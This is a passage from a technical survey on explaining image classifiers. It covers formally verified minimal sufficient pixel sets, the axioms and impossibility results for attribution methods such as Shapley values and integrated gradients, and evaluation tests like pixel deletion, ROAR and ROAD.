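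None of these maps comes with a proof that the marked pixels suffice. A program can produce a set with such a proof by starting with the whole image and going through the pixels one by one. For each pixel, a verifier checks whether the classifier's answer is certain to stay the same when this pixel and those already freed can take any value. If so, the program removes the pixel from the set, and otherwise it keeps it. The set is minimal after one pass, because a pixel that had to stay still has to stay after more pixels are freed. This takes 784 checks for an MNIST digit instead of 2^784. Each check can still be slow, since verifying a network is NP-hard.

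Most recent work makes the checks easier by letting each free pixel change by at most a small amount ε. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the procedure using a toy network with three inputs, three hidden units and two classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the network predicts class 2.

To test whether it can drop input 1, the program lets that input take any value from 0 to 1 and holds the other two at 1. The first hidden unit computes 2·x1 + 2·x2 + x3, so its value lies between 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The same arithmetic gives 3 to 5 for the second unit and 6 to 7 for the third. The class 1 score is the sum of these values with weights 2, 1 and 1, so it lies between 6 + 3 + 6 = 15 and 10 + 5 + 7 = 22. The class 2 score lies between 46 and 55. Class 2 therefore scores higher whatever the value of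 input 1, so the program can drop that input.

Large networks have too many units for this to be quick. Bassan and colleagues therefore merge units that behave alike and widen the ranges to cover the error. Anything they prove for the merged network also holds for the original. If the ranges overlap, the program looks for an actual input that changes the original network's answer. If it finds none, it splits some of the merged units and tries again. In the toy example, with a simplified form of merging, the steps are

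| Inputs held fixed | Hidden units | Class 1 | Class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | all three merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | input 1 can go |
| 3 | all three merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
| 3 | only two merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | input 2 can go |

Input 3 alone is therefore sufficient.

Overlapping ranges don't prove that a pixel matters, because interval arithmetic ignores how units depend on each other. If one unit computes x1 + x2 and another x1 − x2, a bright x2 raises the first and lowers the second. But the upper bound for their sum adds the highest value of each, and no single image can produce both.

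### Set sizes, run times and failed heuristics

Bassan and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the German traffic sign dataset GTSRB. The standard method in the table checks every pixel on the full network. The set sizes are averages after a time limit of 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB, while the run times are for complete runs.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
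|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the image | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Set size, standard method | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Set size, with merging | 204 | 308 | 231 |
| Seconds per image, standard method | 208 | 1,838 | 23,504 |
| Seconds per image, with merging | 122 | 1,181 | 10,235 |

Both methods reach the same set if they run to the end, so merging saves time but doesn't improve the explanation.

The guarantee covers only very small changes. The distance ε was 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB and 0.001 for CIFAR-10, where the network was not very robust. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart, so the changes covered for CIFAR-10 are smaller than one brightness level.

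This changes what a small set means. If no change of size ε to the whole image alters the network's classification, the minimal set is empty, even though the network needs the image to classify it. The set contains the pixels that must be held fixed to prevent such a change from altering the classification, and these are quite different from the evidence for the class. The set's size also depends heavily on ε. In another MNIST experiment, it grew from 59 pixels at ε = 0.007 to 219 at ε = 0.012.

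Bassan and colleagues also checked sets from Anchors and SIS, two methods that rely on sampling or search instead of proofs. Anchors is a later method by the inventors of LIME, and SIS is an earlier version of the approach that Carter and colleagues used to find meaningless pixels that still produce confident answers. On MNIST, at least 75% of each method's sets were not sufficient. The failure rates for Anchors and SIS were 97% and 100% on CIFAR-10, and 83% and 94% on GTSRB.

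These failures show that "sufficient" can't be taken literally in descriptions of these methods, because in most cases an almost invisible change to the unmarked pixels could alter the classifier's answer. They don't show that the methods miss their own targets, which never included withstanding the worst possible change.

### The order of the pixels

The order in which a program tries to drop pixels also affects the size of the set. On MNIST, Bassan and colleagues got sets averaging 153 pixels when they started with the pixels to which the network was least sensitive, and 231 when they went through the image in order. *FAME* points out that this is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is meant to show.

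*FAME* at first avoids choosing an order for the pixels by freeing many at once. Pixels that are harmless to free one at a time can change the answer when freed together. Suppose the predicted class leads its only rival by 1.0, and freeing pixels A, B and C can shrink that lead by at most 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Any two of them can be freed safely, but freeing all three could reduce the lead by as much as 1.2 and change the answer. *FAME* computes these limits for every pixel and every rival class, then looks for the largest group of pixels whose combined effect would still leave the predicted class ahead of every rival. Because the limits can overstate the effect of freeing pixels, *FAME* repeats the process with tighter limits and finally tests the remaining pixels one at a time.

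### Faster checks

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, a program that carries work over from one check to the next, since successive checks differ by only one or a few pixels. It reuses the way the verifier split up the previous problem. It also starts the search for a counterexample from the image that came closest to changing the answer last time, varying only the newly freed pixels. FaVeX was up to 13 times as fast as the better of two earlier strategies on networks with 20 ReLU units, and up to 16 times as fast on those with 100. For the 100-unit network trained on traffic signs, the average time fell from 477 to 30 seconds, with sets of the same size.

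Another problem is that the verifier often runs out of time on larger networks. The usual rule keeps a pixel whenever its check is inconclusive, so the final set mixes pixels that matter with pixels that may not. De Palma and colleagues tried this on a network with 230,000 ReLU units and 17.2 million parameters. Computing a set took four hours per MNIST digit and seven hours per CIFAR-10 image, and every pixel in the resulting sets was kept because its check was inconclusive.

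They propose keeping undecided pixels in a separate group and letting them vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The MNIST sets then averaged 457 pixels, and the time fell to 74 minutes. The verifier had found a counterexample, an image with a different answer, for 207 of these pixels, and 249 were undecided. The CIFAR-10 sets averaged 733 of 1,024 pixels, 467 of them with a counterexample, and took 109 minutes. These averages come from only three images per collection. A set that covers 72% of a picture also explains little about it. The pixels with counterexamples are more informative. In one digit, they pointed to a recognisable change into another digit.

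Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, kept the original, stricter definition, in which a free pixel can take any value in its range. Their program first tries interval arithmetic. If the result is inconclusive, it uses the intervals to simplify the problem for an exact solver. For a network with six layers of 12 units and digits of only 64 pixels, this cut the total time for 180 images from 3,505 to 376 seconds. For a network with six layers of eight units and MNIST digits, the time for 20 images fell from 9,171 to 2,513 seconds.

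The method was slower than the original on most of the smaller networks, and on one MNIST network the time rose from 1,456 to 2,444 seconds. In the six-layer MNIST case, the solver took only 0.13 seconds out of 2,513, so the rest of the program now takes nearly all the time. Gomes and colleagues, however, describe the added steps as a minimal overhead.

### What each guarantee costs in pixels

Methods that don't prove sufficiency can find much smaller sets of pixels. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, train a small network for each image to produce a binary mask. The training rewards small, smooth masks that preserve the classifier's answer and its internal activity. It also fills the area outside the mask with random noise and penalises any change in the answer. On MNIST, 1–2% of the pixels, or roughly 8 to 16, were enough to preserve the classifier's answer and confidence.

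Suhail and colleagues print these masks next to logically sufficient sets, which cover large connected regions of the digits. They give no pixel counts for the logical sets, but results from other studies fill the gap:

| What the chosen pixels guarantee on MNIST | Share of pixels |
|---|---|
| same answer in tests with random noise (Suhail and colleagues) | 1–2% |
| same answer for every change up to 0.007 (Bassan and colleagues) | 8% |
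| same answer for every change up to 0.01 (Bassan and colleagues) | 20% |
| same answer for every change up to 0.25 (De Palma and colleagues) | 58% |
| same answer for any values at all (Ignatiev and colleagues) | 64% |

The percentages are a rough guide because the networks differ, and Ignatiev and colleagues' network only had to distinguish two digits. The 58% also includes undecided pixels that a better verifier might remove.

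Ten pixels may keep the answer under random noise (first row) but fail under a tiny, well-chosen change (second row). Noise changes pixels by far more than 0.007, but it is very unlikely to produce the particular combination of small changes that would fool the network. A set that withstands every tiny change may also lose the answer when noise replaces the rest of the digit. The choice between the two depends on which kind of change the explanation should cover.

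The small masks also depend on human choices. In their ImageNet examples, Suhail and colleagues set the weight on mask size between 5.3 and 80, and they note that a user can control how small the explanation becomes. Some masks greatly increased the classifier's confidence, which rose from 0.59 to 0.89 for a photograph of zucchini. Under RDE, that rise would count as distortion because the method aims to reproduce the original score.

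### The largest networks and images so far

Methods without proofs already work on full-size photographs. RDE and its Frank-Wolfe version ran on VGG-16, which takes 150,528 input values, and Suhail and colleagues applied their method to several standard ImageNet networks, including a vision transformer.

Proofs are limited to much smaller problems. In Gomes and colleagues' experiments, where free pixels can take any value, the networks have a few dozen units and the images have at most 784 pixels. When free pixels can change only slightly, the networks can be far bigger, but the images are still no larger than 32 by 32 pixels. *FAME* reports the first explanations of their kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and De Palma and colleagues use a network with 17.2 million parameters. Their network was specially trained to be easier to verify, and they acknowledge that it is small compared with those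 in many real applications.

Checking a set that another method has proposed takes a single query, instead of the one per pixel needed to build a set. Bassan and colleagues tested Anchors and SIS this way. But even one query is usually too hard for current verifiers when the network is the size of VGG-16 and the image is a full-size photograph.

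## Dividing the score among pixels: axioms and their limits

A sufficient set only sorts pixels into those that must stay and those that can go. An additive attribution gives every pixel a share of the score, and programs can compute or estimate these shares for networks too large for a verifier. One image with a different answer is enough to show that a set is not sufficient, but no such counterexample can show that a share is wrong. Supporters of these methods therefore argue from axioms, rules that any sensible division of the score should obey, because if only one division obeys them all, nobody has to judge it by eye.

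### Four rules for a fair division

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, review the usual axioms. For a classifier f, an image x and a baseline b, the main ones are

- Completeness: the numbers add up to f(x) − f(b). This leaves no part of the difference unexplained.
- Sensitivity: a pixel that never affects the score, on any image, gets 0. A map should not credit pixels that the classifier ignores.
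- Linearity: if one classifier's score is a weighted sum of two others' scores, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps. Otherwise the map for two averaged networks could conflict with the maps for each.
- Symmetry: if swapping two pixels never changes the score, and both have the same value in the image and in the baseline, they get the same number. Any difference between them would be arbitrary.

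Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that slightly stronger versions of these axioms contradict each other. Suppose completeness required the map to sum to the score itself, rather than to the difference from the baseline's score. A classifier that scores 0.7 on every image ignores all its pixels, so sensitivity gives each of them 0, and zeros cannot add up to 0.7. Symmetry causes a similar problem if it drops the condition that the two pixels have equal values. If the score is x1 + x2, swapping the pixels never changes it, so symmetry would then require them to have equal relevance. But for the image (1, 0) and a black baseline, the other three axioms force the map (1, 0).

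Sensitivity also cannot apply only to images near x. Suppose the score jumps from 0 to 1 when pixel 1 becomes brighter than 1/2. If pixel 1 is white in x, no small change to any pixel affects the score, so every pixel would get 0. But with a black baseline, the numbers must add up to 1.

### What the axioms settle

For the Shapley value, the axioms apply to the value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every set S of known pixels. Only one map satisfies all the axioms. To prove this, we start with simple value functions, one for each nonempty set T, that equal 1 if S contains all of T and 0 otherwise. Pixels outside T never change the value, so they get 0 by sensitivity. Pixels inside T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares by symmetry. These shares must sum to 1 by completeness, so each is 1/|T|. Apart from the constant v(∅), every value function is a unique weighted sum of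 these simple ones, so linearity determines the whole map.

A two-pixel example from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, shows the calculation. If pixel 1 is white, the score is 1. If pixel 1 is black, the score is 3/2 when pixel 2 is white and −1/2 when it is black. The image to explain is all white, and v(S) is the average score when the unknown pixels are black or white with equal chance:

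| Pixels known | v(S) | v(S) − v(∅) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 5/4 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1/4 |

The last column equals 1/4 times the simple function for {1}, plus 1/2 times the one for {2}, minus 1/2 times the one for {1, 2}. Pixel 1 therefore gets 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and pixel 2 gets 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

The proof holds for any value function v, so it doesn't determine which v to use. Conditional and marginal replacement give conflicting maps of the matching pixels, but both maps are Shapley values, and each satisfies the axioms for its own value function.

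Deriving integrated gradients requires one more axiom, symmetry. A path method follows a route from the baseline to the image and adds up each pixel's derivative times its movement. Suppose the score is x1·x2, the baseline is black and the image is white. Brightening pixel 1 first gives the map (0, 1), because pixel 1 has no effect while pixel 2 is black. The opposite order gives (1, 0), and the straight line gives (1/2, 1/2). If the method must use a single route from a black image to a white one, symmetry requires all pixels to brighten at the same rate, and the method is then integrated gradients.

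Without that requirement, one can average over all orders of brightening the pixels, which gives the Shapley value with a black baseline. It satisfies the same four axioms but can produce a different map. For the score x1²·x2, integrated gradients gives (2/3, 1/3) and the Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2). Symmetry also doesn't constrain the path if no two pixels in the image have the same value. So the axioms don't determine the baseline or, without further requirements, the path.

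### Close to gradient times input

Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that the axioms are too restrictive, because any method that obeys completeness, sensitivity and linearity approximates a much simpler one. Their argument has three steps:

1. If the score depends on pixel j alone, sensitivity gives every other pixel 0, and completeness gives pixel j the entire difference f(x) − f(b).
2. If the score is a weighted sum of pixels, with weights w_j, linearity adds up these single-pixel maps. Pixel j gets w_j · (x_j − b_j), the gradient times the distance from the baseline.
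3. A smooth score is a linear function plus a remainder R, which comes from the curvature. By linearity, the map is the gradient times (x − b), plus the map of R.

With a black baseline, the main term is the gradient times the input. The error, meaning the length of the map of R, is at most

L · d · M / 2

where d is the number of pixels, M is the largest curvature of f anywhere (the norm of its matrix of second derivatives), and L limits how much the map can change when the scores change. For a linear classifier, M is 0 and the match is exact.

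For other classifiers the bound can be very loose. For the Shapley value with a single baseline, L is at most 2√d, so the bound becomes d^(3/2) · M. For an image of a digit with 784 pixels, that is about 22,000 times the curvature M. The error can be large even with two pixels. For the score x1·x2 and a white image, gradient times input gives (1, 1), while integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give (1/2, 1/2).

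Networks built from ReLU units are also difficult because their scores have kinks, where the second derivative does not exist. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest smoothing the network slightly, then gradually reducing the smoothing. But each kink curves more sharply as the smoothing is reduced, so M grows without limit. Experiments provide better evidence for these networks. In the brain-scan model described earlier, for example, integrated gradients and gradient times input were almost perfectly correlated.

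Integrated gradients doesn't meet the condition on L, which requires that small changes in the scores produce small changes in the map. Adding the ripple 0.01 · sin(10,000 · (x1 − x2)) to a two-pixel classifier changes no score by more than 0.01, but for a white image and a black baseline it changes integrated gradients by +100 for pixel 1 and −100 for pixel 2. A direct calculation gives a separate bound for integrated gradients, M · √d / 2, which the score x1·x2 reaches. So the conclusion still holds for nearly linear classifiers, although the published theorem doesn't cover this method.

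### Every continuous linear map is a weighting of images

Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose to keep linearity and drop completeness and sensitivity. In their place they require continuity, which means that if the scores of a series of classifiers approach those of f on all images at once, their maps approach the map of f. A classical theorem of analysis, the Riesz–Markov theorem, then fixes the form of the map. The number for pixel j is

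φ_j(x, f) = ∫ f(y) dμ(y)

where y runs over all possible images and μ is a signed measure, which may depend on x and j. A signed measure gives each region of the space of images a positive or negative weight. In other words, the map asks for the classifier's score on many images and adds the scores up with fixed weights. Some familiar methods have this form:

| Method | Weights for pixel j |
|---|---|
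| Occlusion | +1 on the image, −1 on the image with pixel j replaced |
| Shapley value with a single baseline | positive on mixtures of image and baseline that keep pixel j, negative on the same mixtures without it |
| Partial dependence | positive and equal on all images where pixel j has its present value |

The gradient map and integrated gradients do not, since the small ripple shows that they are not continuous in this sense.

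Conversely, any choice of finite signed measures produces a linear, continuous attribution, so linearity and continuity alone give no reason to prefer one weighting over another. Someone still has to decide which images to use, how much weight to give each and which scores to subtract. This decision includes the replacement distribution, the comparison image and the way of summarising a pixel's influence.

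Taimeskhanov and Garreau first decide how to divide the score for very simple classifiers, which score 1 if every pixel lies within a certain range and 0 otherwise. With two pixels, the image scores 1 if it falls inside a rectangle. If pixel 1 lies in its range, they give it a positive number equal to the width of pixel 2's range, because when nearly any value of pixel 2 will do, the score depends mostly on pixel 1. They then approximate an arbitrary score f with many small rectangles, add up the maps and shrink the rectangles. In the limit, pixel 1 receives the average of f over all values of pixel 2, which is partial dependence.

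That starting point can produce odd results, though it seems natural for a rectangle. If a classifier scores 0.7 on every image, each pixel gets 0.7, because nothing is subtracted. For the three-pixel classifier at (1, 0, 1), partial dependence gives (1/2, 1/4, 3/4), so the pixel that the classifier doesn't read comes first. Dropping sensitivity allows maps like these, and a user who dislikes them has to choose other weights.

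One could instead choose the measure that does best on some test. Taimeskhanov and Garreau try this for linear classifiers whose important pixels are known, using recall, the share of those pixels that the map finds. The best measures generally differ from one classifier to the next. The choice also depends on the test. Recall, for example, doesn't penalise a map for marking unimportant pixels, so a map that marks every pixel has perfect recall.

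*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) assigns relevance to paths that run through one unit in each layer. The relevances of all paths sum to 1, and a unit's relevance is the sum over the paths through it. This makes relevance comparable across layers, and the framework covers many versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. Once each path has a value, additivity determines the relevance of every group of units, but it leaves the choice of path values open.

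### Opposite behaviour with the same map

People often use a map to predict what would happen if a pixel changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) proves that methods that are complete and linear can fail entirely at this. The paper defines linearity more narrowly than the axiom above. If the score is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, each pixel must get the number it would get if its own function were the whole score. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear in this sense.

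The construction needs only one pixel. Let its value be 0.5, let the baseline be 0, and let the classifier ignore all other pixels. Completeness then forces the pixel's number to be f(0.5) − f(0). Straight lines can connect the score at 0 to whatever the classifier does between 0.4 and 0.6:

| Score at 0 | Score as the pixel goes from 0.4 to 0.6 | Number for the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 |
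| 0 | falls from 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0 | stays at 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.5 |

The first three classifiers have the same map, although they behave differently near the image. The last classifier behaves identically to the first near the image, but its map has the opposite sign. Every other pixel gets 0 in all four cases, so the rest of the map doesn't distinguish the classifiers.

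Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on any rule that uses the map to decide between two local behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". The rule's chance of being right on the rising classifier where it does worst, plus its chance of being right on the falling classifier where it does worst, is at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood being asked about, as a black image usually does. Second, the family of possible classifiers must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere, as ReLU networks are. If the classifier is known to be linear, the theorem doesn't apply, and the map does show how the score changes.

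The rule has to work for the worst classifier, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether it does better on typical ones. They used scores of the form a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. Under a condition on the baseline, the attribution had the wrong sign for the slope with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. The gradient, by contrast, reliably detects whether the score is sensitive to small enough changes in a pixel.

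They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For 20 test examples per network, they used each method to judge whether raising a feature increases the score and whether the score is unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, those three also did no better than guessing. Since they don't obey completeness, the image experiments can't show that the axioms caused the failure. The image experiments also tested single pixels, whereas people usually read a heatmap by regions.

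The numbers in the table are still correct. The 0.5 is how much the score rose when the pixel changed from black to its present value, but it is a mistake to read it as a prediction about nearby images. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near 0 to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the overall result, which doesn't follow from those values.

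They recommend stating the question exactly and then querying the classifier. To find out whether it reacts to a watermark, for example, a user can change the watermark's pixels and record the score. For ten pixels, they calculate that roughly 20,000 random changes would detect a reaction over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how fast the score can change, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Answering a narrower question takes far fewer queries. Lapuschkin and colleagues needed to cut out the source tag only once to see how the horse classifier reacted to its removal, but this didn't show how the classifier would react to every other change to the tag.

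### The dispute over Shapley values

Another, more specific objection to Shapley values is that they can give credit to a pixel that belongs to no minimal sufficient set, as the three-pixel classifier showed. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree where such an irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value in absolute terms. In the two-pixel example above, pixel 1 alone guarantees the score of 1 but gets 0, while pixel 2, which is irrelevant, gets 1/4. Létoffé and colleagues construct similar cases with scores that vary continuously, so the problem is not limited to yes-or-no classifiers.

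Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one even in classifiers that were not built to show this problem. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, examined two decision trees from earlier publications and found it for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to the first tree and 82 of the 486 inputs to the second. For five small classifiers of another type, they found it in 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs they tested. All of these classifiers use tabular data with only a handful of features. Nobody can compute exact Shapley values for a large image network to see how often the problem occurs there.

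One reply is that Shapley values and sufficient sets measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva consider this objection but reject it, because they cannot see what meaning Shapley values could have that would keep them from misleading people. One of their own cases suggests a meaning. The first tree makes a medical diagnosis from nine features. For one patient, age together with either the absence of vomiting or living in a rural zone guarantees the answer 1. The absence of petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin) is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is −0.143, about three times the magnitude of the 0.045 for the absence of vomiting.

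The Shapley value is negative because petechiae alone guarantee the answer 1 in this tree, so learning that the patient has none lowers the expected score. The value therefore reflects evidence against the tree's answer. A doctor might well want to see that evidence, but a list of minimal sufficient sets leaves it out.

The same defence works less well for the two-pixel classifier. Pixel 1 gets 0 because learning its value raises the expected score by 1/4 if pixel 2 is unknown and lowers it by 1/4 if pixel 2 is known. The average is correct, but an explanation of why the score is 1 has to mention pixel 1. A black baseline doesn't help, because the map becomes (1/2, 1) and pixel 2, which is irrelevant, still ranks first.

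Huang and Marques-Silva write that no sound theory can survive a single counterexample. Their counterexamples refute the popular claim that a feature without influence gets 0, but not the uniqueness theorem, which guarantees nothing about sufficient sets. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove a narrower version of the claim. When the method compares an input with single reference inputs, a feature gets 0 if changing it never alters the output for any input.

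Huang and Marques-Silva also point out that irrelevant features never appear in a smallest set of changes that flips the answer. This adds little independent support, because the hitting-set result makes it equivalent to their definition of relevance.

### A different value function

The critics later proposed a repair that keeps Shapley's formula. Létoffé and colleagues replace the expected score with a value function that is 1 if the known pixels are sufficient for the answer and 0 otherwise. A pixel's Shapley value is then the probability that it completes a sufficient set when the pixels are revealed in random order. Political scientists measure voting power similarly, by how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

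| Classifier and image | Expected-score Shapley value | Sufficiency-based Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| two pixels, (1, 1) | (0, 1/4) | (1, 0) |
| three pixels, (1, 0, 1) | (−1/4, −3/8, 1/8) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| three pixels, (1, 1, 1) | (0, 3/8, 1/8) | (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) |

A pixel now gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The new version also works when the classes are names, such as "horse" and "car", which can't be meaningfully averaged. Both versions satisfy the four axioms, so the axioms did not cause the problem.

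But the repair works because Létoffé and colleagues made agreement with sufficient sets one of their requirements, which gives someone interested in expected scores no reason to adopt it. Its values are all 0 or positive, so they can't show evidence against the diagnosis. It also treats a set that keeps the answer in 99.9% of cases the same as one that keeps it half the time, because neither is sufficient. A probability threshold would reduce this problem, but it would have the same drawbacks as for delta-relevant sets.

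The new values are also hard to compute. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) concludes that value functions of this type are at least as hard to compute as the old one. The program nuSHAP therefore estimates the values from random orders of the pixels. For complex classifiers, it treats a set of pixels as sufficient if every image in a limited sample that matches the original on those pixels also gets the same answer. An image outside the sample could still match on those pixels and get a different answer, so the set may not be sufficient.

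Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and 20 MNIST digits, giving both programs the same samples. They measured how well the programs' top five features matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.00 for the digits, but the averages for the tabular datasets ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, so their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the two programs is too sweeping. Comparing only the top five of a digit's 784 pixels is also a demanding test, since two maps could mark neighbouring pixels of the same stroke and score 0. On MNIST, nuSHAP averaged 49 seconds per image and SHAP averaged 281.

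## Testing whether a map is faithful to the classifier

SHAP and nuSHAP can mark different pixels of the same digit, and no axiom determines which map agrees better with the classifier. Researchers therefore test maps by experiment. They either change the image and check whether the classifier's score depends most on the pixels the map ranks highest, or change the network and check whether the map changes too.

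### Removing pixels in order of relevance

Bach and colleagues introduced pixel-flipping together with layer-wise relevance propagation, and Samek and colleagues extended it from single pixels to larger regions. The version known as the deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels or patches from most to least relevant.
2. Replace the highest-ranked one, for example with black, and record the classifier score.
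3. Continue down the ranking until the whole image is gone.
4. Plot the score against the share of the image removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A small area means that the score fell early, which counts in the map's favour.

Suppose an image has four patches and a score of 0.9. Removing patch A lowers the score by 0.4, B by 0.3 and C by 0.1, and D has no effect. For a map that ranks the patches in this order, the scores are

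| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Least relevant first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With straight lines between the points, the area under the first curve is

¼ · [(0.9 + 0.5)/2 + (0.5 + 0.2)/2 + (0.2 + 0.1)/2 + (0.1 + 0.1)/2] = 0.325

The second curve has an area of 0.675, and random orders average 0.5.

The insertion test starts with every patch replaced and restores the most relevant patches first, so a large area is good. If it uses the same fill as the deletion test, the classifier receives the images of the second row in reverse order, and the area is again 0.675. In practice, the two tests usually use different fills. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) describes the common version, which blacks out patches in the deletion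 test but inserts them into a blurred copy of the photograph in the insertion test.

The deletion and insertion areas depend only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels. Gomez and colleagues rescaled the values of one map to make it look increasingly concentrated, and neither area changed. They also measured the correlation between a map's values and the changes in the classifier's score. For five general-purpose methods on bird photographs, it was between 0.32 and 0.57 during deletion, but between −0.12 and −0.04 during insertion. A map can therefore do well on the area tests even if its values are almost unrelated to how much each patch adds to the score.

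Pixel-flipping also treats pixels as if they acted separately, which *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) identifies as a flaw of all variants of the method. The pixels in the four-patch example do act separately. But if a classifier needs only one of a dog's two ears, its score stays high when the first ear is removed and drops when the second is removed, so the curve makes only the second ear look important.

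A steep fall can also mislead. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) ran pixel-flipping with a simple infill that avoids visible artefacts. Integrated gradients produced the fastest initial fall by far, and then the curve flattened. In a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, replacing 10% of the pixels removed most of the score, though the picture looked almost intact. The map had probably highlighted pixels where small changes fool the network. This sensitivity is a property of the network, but few people would take it to mean that those pixels show the dog.

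### Retraining after each removal

Missingness bias also affects the deletion test, since a blacked-out region can lower the score merely because it is unlike anything in the training images. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the highest-ranked share of pixels from every image in a collection, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, any loss of accuracy should come from lost information. On this test, several well-known methods did little better than random rankings.

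However, ROAR retrains a new network, so it measures how informative the pixels are in the data rather than which pixels the original classifier uses. In the example of two pixels that always match, from the discussion of replacements, a correct map ranks pixel 1 first if the original classifier reads only pixel 1. But after pixel 1 is removed, a new network can learn to read pixel 2 and lose no accuracy, so the correct map scores no better than one that ranks pixel 2 first.

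*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports a second problem: the shape of the hole can reveal the class. For example, a network might have to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the hole appears on the object's side, and the retrained network only has to find the hole. Its accuracy stays perfect, so the good map gets a bad score.

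Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that shows which pixels are missing, and x′ the damaged image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask, and the third is the part of that information that the damaged image does not reveal. In the left-or-right task with equally common classes, the mask alone gives 1 bit, which is enough to identify the class. A black fill makes the mask visible, so the third term is 0. The total is therefore 1 bit, even though the remaining pixels add nothing.

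On real images, masks leak a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values. With masks from one attribution method, its accuracy was almost 80%, compared with 85% for complete images.

### Fills that hide the shape of the mask

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each of the four diagonal ones has a weight of 1/12. If some neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise filled pixels by their smoothness.

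Rong and colleagues tested the fill on eight maps by comparing the rankings from different versions of the test:

| Versions compared | Rank correlation, constant fill | Rank correlation, ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| most and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| most and least relevant first, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| with and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
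| with and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a constant value, a smoothed version of integrated gradients ranked last among related methods if the most relevant pixels were removed first, but ranked first if the least relevant were. With the new fill, it ranked first in both tests. Retraining the classifier hardly changes the rankings with this fill, so ROAD skips that step. This cut the time needed to test one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

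The eight maps were integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and three averaged variants of each, so the agreement covers only two families of methods. Agreement between the versions also doesn't prove that their results are right, because they fill in removed pixels the same way. Neighbouring pixels in these photographs have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging the neighbours of an isolated pixel nearly restores it. ROAD therefore probably favours maps that mark solid regions over maps that scatter their top pixels, regardless of which pixels the network uses.

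### Subtracting one order from the other

Changing the fill can still reorder the methods. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, address this with the symmetric relevance gain, which combines the two orders of removal:

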